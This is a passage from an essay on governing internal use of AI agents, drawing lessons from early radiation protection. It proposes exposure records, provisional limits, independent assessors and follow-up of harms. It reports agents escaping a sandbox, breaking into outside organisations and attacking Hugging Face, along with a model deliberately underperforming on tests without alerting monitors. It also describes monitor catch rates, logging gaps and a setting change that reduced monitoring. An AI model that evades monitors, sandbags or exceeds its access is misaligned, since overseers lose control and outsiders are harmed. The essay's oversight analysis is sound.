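Research on AI incidents lacks such records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events involving AI agents, all made public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) caused real harm. The share rises to 40 per cent without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Both percentages describe reported events and cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs ended without trouble. Harrison Martland's count of bone cancers among dial painters had the same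 weakness.

A company could supply the missing total by recording how it uses each model. Here is what a month might look like for an unreleased model. All the figures are invented:

| Work | Agent hours | Permissions | Share monitored | Unmonitored hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a sandbox | 900,000 | Edit one project's code | 99.99% | 90 |
| Research on the main computers | 99,200 | Start training runs; read other models' weights | 99.9% | 99 |
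| Hacking tests | 800 | Attack software without safety filters; install packages from an internet-connected server | 0% | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 99.9% | 989 |

In the bottom row, only one hour in a thousand is unmonitored, but about 80 per cent of those hours are in the hacking tests, which need monitoring most. OpenAI had a similar gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

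If something went wrong, investigators could also use the record to find other work done under the same conditions. Over several years, companies could compare incidents per thousand hours for agents with different permissions.

The record would not show whether agents are communicating, and it would list the permissions that staff granted but not the passwords an agent found for itself. The logs behind it may also have gaps. About 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, partly because the virtual computers had reset. At Anthropic, an evaluator from METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's work look as if it came from another program, which made the work much less likely to be monitored. X-rays cannot tamper with a film badge, but an agent might be able to tamper with its own records. For this reason OpenAI's guidelines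 of September 2026 call for storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

Agent hours also do not predict harm the way roentgens predicted a burn. About 600 R reddened an average patient's skin, whichever hospital's machine delivered it, and a physicist could add one day's exposure to the next. An hour with one AI model may be much more dangerous than an hour with another. Ten agents that work separately for an hour also pose a different hazard from ten that can share stolen passwords, although both count as ten agent hours.

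A narrower measure works better, at least in tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* planted hazards in agents' working environments and recorded whether the relevant text reached the agent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) covers about 34,000 runs for each of two hazards:

| Hazard | Failures when the agent read the text | Failures when it did not |
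|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| Going beyond the apps it was given | 25.3% | 4.7% |

Exposure made both kinds of failure more common, but by very different amounts. Models followed planted instructions about 100 times as often when they had read the text, but crossed a boundary only five times as often. Rates also differed between models, and two versions of Qwen3.5 followed planted instructions in 22 and 16 per cent of the runs in which they had read them. A company could use such figures to compare tests, but not to estimate the probability of harm from a month of ordinary work.

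Kumar and colleagues' registry offers only limited support for autonomy as a more promising unit. In it, 8 per cent of the events involving simple assistants caused real harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. But the assistants appear mostly in demonstrations by researchers, while many of the autonomous systems are included because something had already gone wrong, so we can't attribute the difference to autonomy.

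OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use it, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a level that requires new safeguards. Perplexity could help decide which models need precautions, but it doesn't measure how people use them. The X-ray rules of 1928 had a similar weakness, since they considered a tube's voltage but not its current.

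A unit of exposure can be useful without being directly measurable. *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013) explains that modern dose limits use calculated quantities, which instruments can only estimate. Decades of medical evidence connect those quantities with illness, but no comparable evidence exists for agent hours. Companies therefore have no basis yet for a limit in agent hours that would keep harm below a known level, but they should start keeping exposure records now, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

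### Set provisional limits with a margin and a date for revision

The radiation committees based their first limits on little evidence, called some of them provisional, and later lowered them. They did not set dates for revising them, and the international limit of 1934 lasted 16 years. Setting a revision date for rules on the internal use of AI models would therefore improve on what the committees did.

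OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules with experience. A provisional rule could limit the hours an agent may work without review, or the number of agents that can write to the same server.

The safety margin is harder to transfer. The American committee of 1941 set its radium limit at a twelfth of the lowest amount found in anyone who was ill. OpenAI's long-running model needed about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so a company applying the same margin to time would check its agents every five minutes. An automated monitor could check that often, but a person could not. The 1941 committee did not have to worry that people would become more sensitive to radium, but a margin based on escape time would shrink as models improved, because a later model might escape in four minutes.

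A more ambitious limit would apply to risk itself. Hatz's review includes a proposal, based on nuclear regulation, that developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is one serious incident in 10,000 runs. If a company has seen no incidents, the formula that applied to the seven healthy people of 1941 gives the number of runs, n, that it needs for 95 per cent confidence:

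(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 clean runs would do. The radium committee would have needed decades to observe that many people, while an AI company may be able to finish the runs in days. But the calculation assumes that each run is independent, that the model stays the same, that it behaves in tests as it does in real work, and that staff notice every incident. The evidence becomes much weaker when one of these assumptions fails:

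| What is true of the 30,000 clean runs | Highest risk still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1 in 10,000 per run |
| Monitors catch 80% of incidents | 1 in 8,000 per run |
| Four model versions, which may behave differently, shared the runs equally | 1 in 2,500 per run, for each version |
| The model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well in those | 1 in 1,000 per run |
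| Agents worked in groups of 1,200, and each group behaved as one | 1 in 9 per group |

According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning caught 80 per cent on average, which is the figure in the second row. Monitors without that access caught 52 per cent.

The last row shows the largest effect. Its group size is roughly the number of agents that shared the message board during the Hugging Face attack. If a group that size behaves as one, 30,000 runs amount to 25 independent trials. Even if the correlation between agents in the same group is 1 per cent, a standard correction reduces 30,000 runs to the equivalent of about 2,300.

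Models' ability to recognise tests may be the hardest problem to correct, because running more tests does not help if the model recognises all of them. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. OpenAI has also found that Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately perform badly on tests without alerting monitors built to catch this. This does not show that Astra is inclined to do so, but it makes test results that show no problems harder to trust.

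Even a true risk of 1 in 10,000 might be too high, because a company that makes a million runs a month could expect up to 100 incidents a month. Clean runs also don't rule out a real problem. At the rate of break-ins Anthropic found in its first search, which was well below the threshold, 30,000 runs would include no break-ins about 53 per cent of the time.

Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that nuclear technology never came with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated one and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

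Provisional limits carry over, but mostly as limits on operating conditions: how many agents share a server, how long they work without review, and which tests run without monitoring. Companies do not know enough to claim that risk is below 1 in 10,000. Reviewing the limits on a fixed schedule is also too slow on its own. At one major release every 110 days, a yearly review would come after about three new models, so a new model or a serious incident should also trigger one. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described a revision prompted by an incident. A fixed review date would still be useful in a year without accidents.

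### Keep the evidence out of the company's sole control

US Radium probably delayed protection by about a year when it held back the Harvard report. The company could not hide everything, though, because Martland could test a painter's breath without its permission.

Evidence about AI models is easier to keep private. The records of what agents did are on the developer's computers, and usually only the developer can run the model again. The victim of an attack also has some evidence, but two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of secrecy makes it hard to verify a company's safety claims or decide who is liable for harm.

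Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The system did not monitor the helper agents that Claude launched to handle parts of a task, and simple tricks reliably fooled it. Anthropic had not known about several of the weaknesses.

Independence is harder to secure. US Radium paid Frederick Flinn, but a modern company can influence an assessor without paying, by deciding who gets access next time. A person interviewed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side." OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to write a dissenting report on each safety argument and let every senior reviewer veto a training run. These checks should catch some mistakes, but everyone involved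 works for the company.

Companies object that outsiders could leak secrets or help competitors. Nuclear plants and banks have dealt with much the same worry, and they admit inspectors. An American rule bars certain senior bank examiners, for a year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Secrecy may also protect companies less than they expect. According to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security.

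A more serious objection is that voluntary inspection can leave companies that cooperate worse off than those that refuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors' notes may become evidence in court, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach that a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over. A company that refused inspection would have no such report. This is a reason to require every large developer to accept assessors. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

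The lesson applies even more strongly to AI than it did to radium, because outsiders have no equivalent of Martland's electroscope. Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessors who publish detailed reports at least every three months. The assessors would decide what the reports say, and the company could remove only sensitive information. This would be a large improvement on the present pilots, but it would not guarantee action. New Jersey officials had a letter naming radium in 1923 and still did not stop lip-pointing.

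### Follow up for long enough to catch late harm

Bone cancers caused by radium took an average of 27 years to appear. There is no reason to expect a similar delay in AI models, which have nothing like a slowly growing tumour. Companies also replace models within a year or two, so following one for 27 years would make little sense.

But the effects of a model can outlast it. A password it copied may keep working for months, and code it wrote may stay in use for years. It may also help to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour which nobody reviews during training can spread into later models and their training data. Their example is an error at Anthropic that led to a model being rewarded partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, making the reasoning less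 useful for monitoring. Any harm might appear only when somebody relied on that reasoning to catch a serious problem.

Tracking what a model has produced is therefore more useful than tracking the model itself. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, staff should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, so that they can undo the effects if necessary. Suppose the unreleased model in the table above wrote part of the software that monitors its successor. If staff later found that the unreleased model had been hiding mistakes, they would need to know which parts of the software to check.

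*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring an AI system from deployment until it goes out of service, and reviewing the monitoring after every update. For internal models, monitoring from deployment starts too late, because they can cause harm during training. It may also end too early if harms appear later, as they did at the Orange plant, whose former workers kept developing cancer after it closed in 1926.

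Keeping records is risky because old logs contain passwords, trade secrets and employees' messages that a thief could use. Companies could reduce the risk by removing passwords and storing the rest offline. How long to keep the records is a guess at this stage, but six months would be too short, because Anthropic found its fourth break-in seven months after it happened.

### The case against early rules

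In 1896, Wolfram Fuchs gave sound advice to keep away from the X-ray tube, although he did not know what X-rays were. AI developers can likewise take precautions such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet without a theory of how future AI systems will think. Some people think it is too soon to write safety rules for AI, because today's researchers may know as little about future systems as Röntgen knew about nuclear reactors. This is a good argument against detailed rules that depend on such a theory, but a weaker one against precautions like disconnecting the test.

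Early rules can also use the wrong measure. Elihu Thomson's advice on X-ray tubes covered only skin burns. The exposure record above could mislead people in a similar way if a regulator limited the unmonitored share. The company could cut that share from 0.10 to 0.06 per cent by doubling its harmless coding work, without changing the hacking tests at all. A limit on unmonitored hours in each kind of work would be harder to evade, but companies would argue about what counts as a hacking test.

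Once a rule exists, it can be difficult to remove. The ALARA principle took its modern form in the 1970s, and governments are still arguing about it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a British government review has questioned how the principle works in practice, separately from the American attempt to drop it. An AI rule that lasted as long would outlast dozens of generations of models. This is a stronger reason to give a rule an expiry date than to have no rule, because the strict recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 were relaxed within a few years.

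A company that adopts strict rules when others don't may also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI uses this argument to support rules that all the leading developers would share. Shared rules would reduce the problem, but they would take longer to agree on and to correct.

The most persuasive objection to strict rules is that they could stop developers from learning how their models fail. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It found the problems with its long-running model only after staff had begun to use it, including that the model became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, it followed them for longer. Several weeks after staff regained access, the company had seen no further serious attempts to get around its safeguards. A rule against all internal use until the model had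 passed every test might have left this weakness undiscovered until release.

OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and a few weeks is a short time, but it is probably right. Early X-ray work partly supports it, since the first users learned that X-rays cause burns by being burned. They learned slowly because they kept no record of exposure and many kept putting their hands in the beam. OpenAI learned faster because only a limited group used the model, monitors recorded what it did, and the company could withdraw it. Those conditions are themselves early rules, so the example supports limited, monitored use much more strongly than unrestricted use.

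Limited use can still harm outsiders. OpenAI learned a great deal from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face bore part of the harm.
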